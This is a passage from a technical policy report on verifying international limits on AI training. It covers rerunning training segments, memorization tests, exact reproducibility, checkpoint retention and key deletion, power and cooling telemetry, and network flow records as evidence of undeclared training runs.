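3. It compares the resulting weights with the later checkpoint.
4. If they are close enough, the segment passes.

To keep the model secret, the operator first hands over only fingerprints of the transcript. It later loads the files themselves onto a separate cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

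Today's chips don't save the snapshots that Shavit's plan requires, so a preservation freeze would give inspectors only the operator's own checkpoints. Rerunning segments of the training can still show whether those checkpoints belong together. Shavit also anticipated that an operator might report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from fresh weights. He proposes requiring every run to start from weights generated from a short seed by a known procedure. Ten of the eleven jobs in the example would immediately fail that requirement because they start from trained weights.

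In the example, repeating the hour between two saves takes about 10,000 GPU-hours, or just over four days on 100 H100s at the same efficiency. Holding the 2.8 TB of weights and optimizer state would alone take 35 of these chips, with 80 GB of memory each. The save interval the operator chooses determines how much computing the test takes, because the verifier can only compare results where a checkpoint exists.

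The number of segments to repeat depends on how much falsification the verifier wants to catch. An hourly series for the whole month has about 720 segments. If a tenth of them were false and the verifier repeated 20 at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment would be about

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%,

at the cost of 200,000 GPU-hours, or 2.8% of the original run. If only one segment were false, the same effort would find it less than 3% of the time.

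The weights from the repeated segment will not match the later checkpoint exactly, so the verifier also has to decide how close is close enough. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, divide the mismatch by the distance that the weights travelled:

error = distance(repeat, reported end) ÷ average of distance(start, repeat) and distance(start, reported end)

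An error near zero means the repeated run ended almost where the operator said the original did. The limit on acceptable error has to be loose enough to pass honest operators but strict enough to catch cheating. *PoTS* (2025) proposes setting it from the spread between the auditor's own repeated runs.

### A cheaper test, and the cheating it misses

Choi and colleagues were looking for something cheap enough to apply to every segment. They found that a language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has never seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues. For a piece of text, they measured

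memorization = average error on unseen text − error on this text.

If the transcript is true, memorization of each stretch of data should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it. The verifier can test this by running the model, without any training.

They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also looked at published checkpoints of models from the open Pythia family with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and the effect was clearer in the larger ones. When run on 1% of the data in each segment, the new tests took about 1.3% as much computing as the training.

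The researchers then tested ways an operator could cheat. They joined the start of one training run to the end of another, but this left an abrupt jump in the weights, and the model showed no memorization of the data it had supposedly seen earlier. They tried to hide such a jump by inserting checkpoints made by averaging the models on either side, but these showed no trace of the data that should have produced them. The memorization test also detected when they skipped as little as 5% of the data in a segment.

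That last result is useful for the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, where an operator has to explain what its chips did. The operator could hide a forbidden run by claiming that a permitted one used those chip-hours. If it overstates how much data the permitted model was trained on, the test has a good chance of exposing the false claim.

The test fails, however, when the operator trains on more data than it reports, which is how an operator would understate the size of a run. The verifier can't check for memorization of text it has never been given. Choi and colleagues could still catch such additions by repeating the segment. When they put all the extra data in one place, the weights also moved suspiciously far. They concede that a modest addition in a few segments would go undetected. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, later compared the statistical method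 with their own and likewise found that it doesn't reliably detect added data.

Choi and colleagues' full procedure also requires fixing the order of the data before training begins, so that the operator can't choose data afterwards to fit the weights. The procedure therefore doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training. This limitation matters more now than in 2023, because reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of the work on new models.

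### From close matches to exact ones

Repeated runs differ because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each 0.4 disappears in rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips or cluster sizes combine the pieces in different orders. The differences start in the last digits, but they grow because each training step builds on the one before.

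In 2023 this looked like a basic limit on the method, and Shavit listed it among the reasons a verifier couldn't simply repeat a whole run. Several groups have since produced exact matches, though mostly with models much smaller than the one in the example.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer compute at higher precision than necessary, round the intermediate results, and record the rounding decisions for the auditor to copy. They got identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU for an image model with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 with 117 million. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that the trainer needs a lot of space to store all those decisions.

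Another solution is to make every machine add in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced a library of operations that do this, as part of a system for settling disputes between trainers who report different results. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, then used the library to train a model with 1.61 billion parameters from start to finish. They also kept the order of the data the same however many machines took part. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and published them all, along with the data and the code. Anyone can repeat a step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and should get the published result to the last bit. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take far too long, so they ask many volunteers to check a few steps each.

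Xia and colleagues worked with larger models but an easier kind of training. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, training only a small set of added weights, and reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit. The auditor needed the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer. In one test, they planted three falsehoods in a run of 100 steps and picked ten steps at random to check. At the eighth of these, the auditor's program caught a false report of an update's size and stopped. It had repeated 34 steps and taken about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Spot checks can take this large a share of the training time when the run is short and checking each selected step requires repeating several steps before it.

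Making a run exactly repeatable also slows it down. Xia and colleagues found that training the 7-billion-parameter model took 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the texts. Nearly all of the increase came from forcing the chips to work in a fixed order. If the same held for the example cluster, its 30-day run would take 34 to 45 days. Shavit expected operators to accept a burden of 1% of their computing costs much more readily than 20%, so the slowdown is a serious obstacle to making exact repeatability a permanent requirement.

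Liu and Sharma's system avoids storing most of the checkpoints by taking a fingerprint of the weights at every step and repeating 1% of the steps during the run. With a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, steps took up to 19% longer. The practical version relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine and assumes the trainer can't forge what that program does. A university might reasonably trust this arrangement to check a rival's research paper, but a government would have less reason to trust it in another government's data center.

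*Hawkeye* may suit a preservation freeze better because the operator doesn't have to prepare anything in advance. It exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's chips, including their rounding, on an ordinary processor, as long as the auditor knows which GPU did the original work. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training, but an exact repeat also has to match everything else, including the order in which thousands of chips combined their corrections.

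With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can prove the result of a computation without revealing the data or weights, and no one has to repeat the computation. Proving a whole training process this way is still very slow. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an earlier system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a fairly small image model. *zkLLMPoT* avoids most of that work by proving properties of a finished checkpoint, but an inspector can't learn from such a proof how much training produced the checkpoint.

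So exact repetition works, but nobody in this line of research has shown it on a run like the example, which uses 10,000 chips and trains a model more than a hundred times the size of Gensyn's. If the operator hasn't prepared for exact repetition, the verifier can only make approximate comparisons. Those would probably expose an invented history, but not a small addition of data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates checking declared uses of computing from ruling out undeclared ones. Repeating a training segment helps only with the first. A perfect match shows that training on the declared data turns one checkpoint into the other, but the original computation could have taken place anywhere, and an undeclared run may have left no files. The method also needs a cluster that both sides trust with the model, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

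### How checkpoints disappear

A checkpoint passes through several places, and software may delete it from each. The chips first copy their weights and optimizer state into the main memory of their servers. Training can then continue while a background program writes the copy to disk. In small runs by Xia and colleagues, this cut the pause at each save from about 184 milliseconds to 5.5. The copy in memory lasts until the next save overwrites it, the job ends or the power fails. Google's 2023 report on its Gemini models describes restarting after breakdowns from spare copies of the model in memory instead of from regular saves on disk. A site that does this may have fewer checkpoints on disk than an inspector would expect.

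The training program copies the checkpoint from memory to drives inside the servers, to shared storage, or to both. Operators often treat the servers' own drives as scratch space and clear them when the job ends. On shared storage, the training program usually deletes checkpoints itself, according to a setting for how many to keep. An older saving tool in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, keeps the latest five by default. PyTorch Lightning, a popular training framework, keeps one unless the user asks for more. Hugging Face's Trainer keeps them all unless the user sets a limit, but without a limit, a large model's checkpoints will soon fill the available space. Some programs can also keep the checkpoints with the best test results instead of the latest, which leaves gaps in the series.

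Suppose the example run saves a checkpoint every hour and keeps the last five. When the sixth save is complete, the program deletes the first. The oldest surviving checkpoint is four hours old just after a save and nearly five hours old just before the next. The five checkpoints span four complete segments, about 0.6% of the month's training. A verifier could repeat all four segments, find no errors, and still learn nothing about the other 716 hours beyond the reported step count.

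If inspectors got access to the site 24 hours after the call for an inspection, every checkpoint from before the call would be gone if the run continued and nobody stopped the deletion. If the run ended before they arrived, the last five checkpoints would stay on the disk until someone deleted them. The operator has a strong commercial reason to keep the final weights, since they are what it paid for, but much less reason to keep the optimizer state or the earlier checkpoints once the model is finished.

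Save intervals vary widely. BigScience saved BLOOM every three hours, so if it had kept the latest five checkpoints, the oldest would have been 12 to 15 hours old. Gensyn's interval of 100 steps would mean a save every eight minutes in the example run, and keeping every checkpoint would take about 15,000 TB. Keeping that many checkpoints is easy for a small model, since a checkpoint of 1.61 billion parameters needs only about 23 GB at 14 bytes per parameter. Engineers choose the interval mainly by weighing the time it takes to save against the work a breakdown would lose.

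Many operators also keep milestones, which are checkpoints exempt from the usual deletion, because they may want to return to one if training goes wrong or compare how the model's abilities developed. In the example, a milestone every 10,000 steps would mean one about every 13 hours, or 53 over the month. These would give a verifier an outline of the whole run, but repeating the training between two of them would take about 134,000 GPU-hours. If the operator strips out the optimizer state to save space, the verifier can still look for memorized data and measure how far the weights moved, but it can't resume training properly.

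### What keeping them would cost

If the operator has to keep every hourly save for 72 hours, it needs

72 × 2.8 TB ≈ 202 TB.

Amazon's long-standing list price for standard cloud storage is about $23 per terabyte per month. The cost estimates below apply that rate to four policies.

| Policy for the example run | How far back it reaches | Storage | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five hourly saves | 4 to 5 hours | 14 TB | $320 |
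| Every hourly save for 72 hours | 3 days | 202 TB | $4,600 |
| One milestone every 10,000 steps | Whole run, with 13-hour gaps | 148 TB | $3,400 |
| Every hourly save | Whole run | 2,016 TB | $46,000 |

The fast storage next to AI chips can cost several times as much, but the operator can move older copies to cheaper storage. If a GPU-hour costs $2, the chips for the month cost $14.4 million, and the 72-hour policy adds about 0.03% to that. Keeping every save would add about 0.3% for each month of storage. Cost is therefore a weak argument against preserving checkpoints, at least for a model of this size.

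Storage space is a more practical problem. A run that normally keeps five checkpoints may have little more than 14 TB set aside for them, and a ban on deletion would add 67 TB a day. The disk could fill up within hours and crash the run. To prevent this, the operator has to be able to move older checkpoints to other storage. An order that also forbids moving them could cause a crash that destroys the contents of memory.

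Seventy-two hours would cover the 24 hours in Article X but not the dispute route in the same draft, which can take six and a half days. Keeping every save for that long would take 437 TB of storage and cost about $10,000 a month at the same rate.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to store less. The trainer commits to fingerprints of all its segments, and a random draw then selects the ones to be checked. The trainer keeps those and deletes the rest. Since nobody can predict the draw, the trainer can't prepare only the segments that will be kept. A treaty could use the same method to preserve evidence from an entire run without storing all of it, but the draws would have to start before anyone suspected the operator, because a later order couldn't sample segments that had already been deleted.

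### The keys have to survive too

Operators often encrypt their checkpoints, because a stolen copy of the weights would give a competitor the whole model. Someone could then destroy the evidence by deleting the key, typically 32 bytes long, instead of erasing 2.8 TB. This makes the file permanently unreadable, and it is a standard way for data centers to wipe drives. The files' dates and sizes may still be visible, but nobody can load the model, count its parameters or repeat a segment.

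How quickly a key can disappear depends on where it is stored. Amazon's key service makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes a key, and they can cancel the deletion in the meantime. A self-encrypting drive can replace its internal key in seconds. A cloud customer that holds its own key can delete it at any time. Many systems use one key for each file and a master key that unlocks the file keys, so losing either the checkpoint's file key or the master key is enough to lose the checkpoint.

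The operator can keep the keys in its own building with the checkpoints instead of handing them over, but it has to suspend any scheduled deletion and retain old keys when it switches to new ones. It should also show that the keys still work, for instance by decrypting a few files that the inspectors pick at random and confirming that they load. It can do this without letting the inspectors see the weights.

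## What do power and cooling measurements show?

Power and cooling measurements can show when a cluster was working, roughly how hard, and in some conditions whether it was training, even if the operator has destroyed the run's checkpoints or their encryption keys. A run draws megawatts for days or weeks. That electricity passes through a series of meters, and nearly all of it leaves the building as heat, through cooling equipment that has its own sensors. The readings don't contain the model or its data.

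### From the chip to the grid

The intervals in this table are rough norms for what monitoring systems store. Each site chooses its own.

| Measuring point | What it measures | Typical stored interval | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in the chip | Power, temperature, clock speed, utilization | 1 to 60 seconds | Operator or cloud provider |
| Server's management controller | Power of the whole server, fan speeds, air temperature | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | Owner of the server |
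| Rack power unit | Power per outlet or circuit | 1 to 5 minutes | Operator, or the landlord of a leased building |
| Backup power equipment | Load on each supply path, battery charge, faults | 1 to 15 minutes, plus a log of events | Building operator, sometimes the manufacturer's monitoring service |
| Coolant loop | Flow, temperature in and out | 1 to 15 minutes | Building operator |
| Utility's meter | Energy delivered to the site | 15 to 30 minutes | Electricity company |

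The management controller is a small separate computer on the server's main board, which keeps working when the server itself is off.

Sensors usually take readings much more often than the database stores them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* gives a rate of tens of updates per second for Nvidia's on-chip readings, but a monitoring program may keep only one value a minute to save space. The example cluster of 10,000 chips completes a training step every 4.8 seconds. Suppose the site draws 14 MW for the 3.6 seconds in which the chips compute and 10 MW for the 1.2 seconds in which they pool their corrections, an average of 13 MW. A one-minute average covers twelve and a half steps and is always between 12.96 and 13.04 MW. A 15-minute average varies by only about 3 kW either way. The 4.8-second cycle is effectively absent from both records, and no later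 analysis can recover it. Some systems store a momentary value instead of an average. Those values would jump between 10 and 14 MW, which shows that the load is uneven but not how regularly it repeats.

Averaged readings still show the total energy, the start and end of the run, and any long interruption. If a breakdown stops the example run for 20 minutes and the draw falls to 3 MW, at least one 15-minute reading will drop to about 6 MW or lower.

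The cooling system provides a second estimate of the same energy. For water,

heat removed (kW) ≈ 4.2 × flow (litres per second) × temperature rise (°C).

A cooling loop that carries 240 litres of water per second and warms it by 10 °C is removing about 10 MW of heat. An operator that says its chips were idle that week would have to explain where the heat came from. Coolant readings would not show the rapid rises and falls in power use during training, even if someone took them every second, because water and metal heat up slowly.

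Each power measurement also includes the ones below it, from the chips to the server, the rack, and eventually the utility's meter. If an operator edits the chip readings to make a busy cluster look idle, the readings at the next level up will still include several megawatts that the edited ones don't account for.

### Why training has a rhythm

The chips in a synchronous run compute and wait together, so their changes in power add up. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a 2025 paper by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that computing takes much more power than communicating, so runs on tens of thousands of GPUs cause large swings. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), measured swings repeat at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. The paper's illustrative cluster of 100,000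 H100s swings by 66.7 MW if every chip goes from full power to idle and back. On the same assumption, this report's example cluster would swing by 6.7 MW, so the 4 MW above is fairly mild.

Longer dips occur when the run pauses to save a checkpoint or loses a machine. The 2026 review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes facility power falling within seconds from near full load towards an idle level of 20% to 25%, then recovering as quickly. Dips at saves have become less reliable evidence because a program that writes checkpoints in the background barely pauses. Dips at failures are harder to avoid because the other chips can't continue without the missing machine.

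Inference has a different power pattern from training because people send requests when they are awake. Its power use is also irregular within each second, because software keeps adding new requests to the batch and removing finished ones, so the chips have no fixed cycle. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers which found that only about 3% of power capacity was spare under training, where servers peak together, compared with about 21% under inference.

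Even a month of 15-minute readings can distinguish a steady 13 MW load from one that climbs every morning. The steady load would fit a training run, but it would also fit a site that processes documents in bulk or runs AI agents around the clock.

### Can software tell training from inference?

The chip's own counters are the most convenient data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* recorded nine of them once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. The paper used these readings to train a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. At that rate, an honest inference site with 10,000 chips would have around 300 flagged at any moment, so a verifier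 would have to look for large groups of flagged chips.

The researchers also spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. In the last round, the evader knew exactly how the classifier worked. One trick was to train for four seconds across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. The improved classifier caught 43% to 87% of the training when it faced disguises of this kind that it hadn't seen before. It caught at least 99.6% when the training used several chips at once, and a run large enough to break a treaty limit needs thousands. These figures hold only if nobody has forged the counters, and an operator that controls the software could report invented ones.

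A probe outside the chip avoids that problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reports 930 five-second recordings from a probe clamped around the power cables of an H200, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The paper's classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The paper also tests four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The most effective disguise updated only a small set of added weights, between long stretches of inference. A classifier trained on the other three disguises detected it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%.

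In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying work by power use would probably be difficult against a determined state, though perhaps feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that learns what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flags anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden within declared inference on the test day, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

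This method depends heavily on a reference recording that contains no hidden training. When Kimpson included 18 windows of training among the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector no longer caught any hidden training of one kind. It still raised no alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The model was also very small, with 168 million parameters.

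These experiments used measurements from individual chips, but an inspector is more likely to have a reading for a whole building. Kimpson and colleagues simulated that case. Their detector tracks how often training steps repeat, even as the rate changes. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs when the meter took two or more readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to about a third. The example run's 4.8-second steps repeat at 0.21 cycles per second, below the range of 0.3 to 1.7 that the detector searches. To detect that run, the verifier would have to extend the range downwards, which requires analyzing longer stretches of data at a time.

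The only disguise that worked well in the simulation was greatly varying the amount of work in each training step. In its strongest form, this hid up to 73% of five-minute windows from the detector, which still caught 87% of such runs within a day. A small model trained this way needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. An operator might accept the extra computing for a secret project, but it would also make the violation larger.

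The sampling rate is a bigger obstacle for a preservation freeze than the disguises. Ordinary building records are far too coarse for these methods, so only a site that already keeps chip readings every second or so would have something to classify. These readings take little storage. Nine 8-byte readings a second from each of 10,000 chips come to about 1.9 TB a month, less than a single full checkpoint of the example model. Two readings a second from one facility meter come to about 41 MB a month. A treaty could require both in advance, and a freeze would then have to stop the monitoring database from thinning them out.

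### What blurs the pattern

Many clusters run several kinds of workload at once. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models training and inference sharing a pool of chips, where inference has priority and training uses the rest. At such a site, training would expand at night as user demand fell, flattening the daily curve that normally identifies inference. The fast rhythm of training may be a more reliable sign. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector still found the main training run when it made up only 20% of the load.

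The detector finds a regular cycle, but other things can produce one too. On a real A100, the chip's own power management produced one at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second. Large batches of inference and small training runs that the treaty permits can also produce one. An alarm is therefore a reason to check the scheduler logs and checkpoints for the same hours, and would be weak evidence without them.

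Reinforcement learning is harder to identify from power measurements. Minutes of generation may separate one update from the next, or one group of chips may generate continuously while a smaller group trains. Most of the building then looks like it is running inference. The updates may also come at irregular times, since some answers take much longer to generate than others. Kimpson and colleagues limited their claims to synchronous training with a regular step, and the other experiments mainly used ordinary training and fine-tuning, so their accuracy figures may not apply to reinforcement learning.

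Power smoothing can remove the rhythm for entirely innocent reasons. Grid operators dislike large loads that rise and fall every few seconds, because repeated swings can set up resonance and strain equipment. Operators have several ways to flatten them:

- Chips can limit their own swings. Nvidia has given its GB200 controls that limit how fast power changes, hold it above a set minimum, and delay the drop when work stops.
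- Software can fill the gaps with useless computation. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that does this during the communication phase and draws up to 800 watts.
- Batteries or supercapacitors can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute.
- A scheduler can delay the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their peaks don't coincide, as *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes. This helps with several jobs but does nothing for one run that fills the cluster.

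These methods leave different traces. A battery that cancels the power swings has to charge and discharge in time with them, so its own power readings show the swings that the utility's meter no longer records. A single environment variable turns on the filler program, and Slurm would have stored that variable with the job if the operator had enabled the option to save it. Filler work also uses energy without training anything, so it makes the run look larger than it was. Because a training run can now draw steady power, a flat power curve is no longer a sign of inference, and it isn't enough on its own to suggest concealment.

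### How much computation the energy allows

Total energy is a cruder measure than rhythm but survives averaging and most smoothing. Assume that each chip in the example cluster accounts for 1.3 kW, including its share of the servers, network, storage and cooling. Then

10,000 × 1.3 kW = 13 MW,

13 MW × 720 hours = 9,360 MWh, or about 9.4 GWh in 30 days.

The 1.3 kW per chip is plausible for this class of hardware. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites a test in which an eight-chip H100 server peaked at 8.4 kW during training, or 1.05 kW per chip. The remaining 0.25 kW per chip would cover everything outside the server.

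An inspector can also start with the energy and work back to the largest run it could have supported. A chip that draws 1,300 watts at its full peak of 10^15 FLOP per second uses 1.3 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP. A run at the treaty limit then needs at least

10^24 × 1.3 × 10^-12 = 1.3 × 10^12 joules, or about 360 MWh.

Reaching the limit takes about 900 MWh at a more realistic 40% utilization. To be safe, the inspector should assume that the chips ran at full speed in an 8-bit format that doubles their peak speed, which lowers the minimum to 180 MWh. If a site with these chips used less than that over the whole period, it almost certainly didn't break the limit, and the inspector can tell this without learning anything about the work it did. The minimum is lower for newer chips that do more computation per joule and for chips that run slowly to save power, so the inspector still needs the hardware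 inventory.

This clears a small site, or one that was mostly switched off. The example cluster uses 180 MWh in 14 hours. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* gives an idle level of 20% to 25%, at which the cluster would use between 1.9 and 2.3 GWh in an idle month. That range spans about 470 MWh, and a run of 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization would add only about 700 MWh to the idle total. An inspector who doesn't know the site's idle power accurately could therefore mistake most of a forbidden run for idle chips.

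A busy site with a legal workload has even more room to hide something. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied an operator that declares some work, does it as cheaply as possible, and spends the energy it saves on hidden work. Multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying other numbers because fewer transistors switch, and 8-bit arithmetic takes less than 16-bit. The hidden work can't exceed

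(range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. On A100 chips, declared 16-bit operations used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, while hidden 8-bit operations used as little as 0.51. In the worst case, the formula allows hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the same period at its declared precision. The ratio can exceed 1 because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit.

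That is an upper limit that a real cheat may not be able to reach. The experiments therefore included pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The cheating job hid up to 41% of the chip's capacity.

The ceiling falls from 1.16 to 0.34 if the verifier can rerun the declared work on its own hardware. To do this, the verifier must know the clock speed of the original run, and nobody has a deployable way to check that yet. The ceiling falls to 0.059 if we assume that the hidden work resembles part of a real language model and that the chip was busy throughout.

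On a large cluster, hiding even 5.9% of the computation would hide a lot. At full speed, the example cluster could do 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, and 5.9% of that is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still over the limit. Hiding 41% would leave room for the entire example run. These figures are only rough illustrations, because the fractions come from individual A100s and on-chip energy readings, and Kimpson and colleagues offer no version for a whole facility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accordingly combines power meters with partial reruns in its version of compute accounting, but lists the modelling this requires as an open problem.

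### Readings outside the operator's reach

The utility's meter is usually the least detailed instrument in the chain, but it is the one the suspect doesn't control. The electricity company bills from its readings, so the company and its customer both had reason to check them, as with a cloud bill. An administrator who wipes every server on the site can't delete the company's copy. For the example month, that copy would contain 2,880 quarter-hour readings, enough to show when the computing started and ended, any long interruption, and the total energy used. The readings would fit in a spreadsheet, and no one could learn anything about the model from them.

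A freeze should name the utility because an order addressed to the data center's operator doesn't bind it. The utility may hold more than billing data. Grid control centers often poll large substations every few seconds. Some substations have phasor measurement units, which typically record voltage and current 30 or more times a second, fast enough to capture the rhythm of a training run if the unit is close to the site. Utilities install these instruments to watch for disturbances and have little reason to keep months of uneventful readings, so any request for the readings has to go out early.

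The meter records only the electricity that passes through it, so it misses any that the site generates itself. It may also cover other buildings or tenants. Some large AI data centers run their own gas turbines, and for these the gas supplier's delivery records are the equivalent outside source. If the government owns the utility and also sponsors the suspected run, the readings are independent of the operator but not of the government. To hide the power use, the government would have to alter the substation's records as well as the bills, but a missing 13 MW would be easy to overlook in the totals of a national grid.

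## What do network records show?

Unlike power readings, network records can often show where a model came from or where it went, because large transfers pass through routers and switches that count traffic. On the front-end network, operators often log which addresses exchanged data and how much. On the back-end network, where the evidence of training is clearest, they usually log only how much data passed through each port.

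### How a router makes a flow record

Data crosses a network in packets, typically of about 1,500 bytes, though data centers often use packets of up to 9,000. Each packet has a header with the sender's and receiver's addresses, a port number for the program at each end, and the protocol. A router running NetFlow, a format that Cisco introduced in the 1990s, treats packets that share these five values as one flow. It opens an entry for the first packet and adds the size of each later one to a running total. When the connection closes, goes idle or reaches a time limit, the router sends the entry to a collecting server and deletes it from its own memory. IPFIX, an internet standard that is based on NetFlow, works the same way but lets operators add fields.

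With sFlow, a third format, the switch copies the header of one packet in every few thousand instead of keeping running totals for each flow. The collecting server scales up these samples to estimate total traffic. Busy routers often sample for NetFlow and IPFIX too, because tracking every packet on a fast link takes too much processing.

Sampled records are good evidence of a large transfer's size. The example model's 2.8 TB checkpoint fills about 1.9 billion packets of 1,500 bytes. If the router samples one packet in 4,096, it still catches about 470,000 of them, enough to estimate the total to within about 0.3%. But if an engineer logs in briefly to start the run and exchanges 200 packets with the server, there is only a 5% chance that any of them appears in the record, so sampled records are poor evidence of who ordered the run.

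Encrypting data doesn't hide its transfer from flow records, because these records don't contain the data itself. A private tunnel between two sites hides more, because a router outside the tunnel records only its two ends, not the machines behind them.

### Datasets, checkpoints and restarts

In the example run, the most visible events on the front-end network are the hourly saves, when each of the 1,250 servers sends its 2.24 GB share of the checkpoint to storage. If the storage can take in 100 GB a second, each burst of traffic lasts about half a minute. An inspector who found 720 such bursts in a month would have evidence of 720 saves, even if only the last five checkpoints still existed. The records wouldn't show that the weights had changed, but the times of the bursts should match the save times in the training program's output.

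Restarts are visible too, since the servers must read the last checkpoint from storage before they can continue. An inference service also reads a model from storage when it starts, but it doesn't need to write a new one every hour.

The training data is much harder to see. At four bytes per token, the example's 8.6 trillion tokens come to 34 TB, which would take 46 minutes to arrive over a 100 Gbit/s link. The data may have arrived months before the run, or on physical drives. During the run, the whole cluster needs only 64 MB of text per step, or about 13 MB a second, which is easy to miss among other traffic. Training on video would need far more data.

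These records exist only where flow logging is switched on, and operators are more likely to log the link to the internet than the traffic between servers and storage. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya counts storage traffic as part of the back end and notes that some sites give storage its own network while others run it through shared switches. An order to preserve "front-end records" could therefore miss the checkpoint traffic at some sites.

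### A checkpoint leaves the building

Suppose someone copies the 2.8 TB checkpoint to another site over a 100 Gbit/s link, which carries 12.5 GB a second:

2.8 × 10^12 ÷ (12.5 × 10^9) = 224 seconds.

With packet headers included, the copy takes about four minutes. A single connection rarely fills such a fast link over a long distance, so the copying program might open 16 at once. Without sampling, the router would then make 16 records like this one.

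| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Start | 9 March, 02:10:00 |
| End | 9 March, 02:13:58 |
| Source | Storage server at the site, port 50112 |
| Destination | Outside address, port 443 |
| Protocol | TCP |
| Packets | 121 million |
| Bytes | 181 billion |

The records add up to 2.9 TB, which is more than the size of the file because the router also counts part of the headers. An inspector who knows the size of the checkpoint could recognize the match, but a backup or a video archive might be just as large. The destination address is more useful because it leads to whoever received the file. The recipient and the internet provider that carried the traffic may have their own flow records, which the suspected operator can't delete.

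The router also counts all the bytes sent through each port. If the operator stores that count every five minutes and the whole transfer falls within one interval, the link's average for that interval would be nearly 80 Gbit/s. Sending the 16-bit weights alone would take about half a minute and raise the average by only about 11 Gbit/s.

An operator could make the transfer harder to notice by sending the checkpoint slowly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that a chatbot service may add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token it sends. If the example cluster served customers at 1,000 tokens per second per chip, it would send out about 2 GB a second, or 173 TB a day. Spread over a day, the checkpoint would increase that traffic by only 1.6%. The increase would be hard to see in port totals, but flow records would still show one address receiving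 terabytes when most customers receive a few megabytes. To hide that, the operator would have to divide the checkpoint among thousands of addresses that look like customers, or carry it out on a portable drive, which leaves no network record outside the site.

### What crosses the back-end network in one step

To see how training looks on the back-end network, assume that each copy of the example model occupies 80 chips, so that the cluster holds 125 copies. Each chip has its own 400 Gbit/s port. One step of 4.8 seconds then goes roughly as follows:

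1. For 3.6 seconds, the chips compute. They exchange intermediate results within each copy of the model, but the copies have nothing to send one another.
2. The copies pool their corrections, or gradients. At 32 bits per parameter, these come to 0.8 TB per copy, or 10 GB per chip. Chips that hold the same slice of the model pass pieces around a ring, once to add them up and once to distribute the result, so each chip sends about 20 GB.
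3. The optimizer updates the weights, the traffic falls away, and the next step begins.

Sending 20 GB in the 1.2 seconds allowed for pooling uses a third of the port's capacity. In practice, software starts pooling some corrections while the chips are still computing others, so the boundary between computing and pooling is less clear.

Large operators have reported the same pattern in production. Alibaba's engineers wrote in 2024 that language model training on their network produces a small number of periodic bursts from each server, at up to 400 Gbit/s. Meta's engineers reported that year that traffic in their training clusters switched on and off within milliseconds and bursts could reach the full speed of the network cards.

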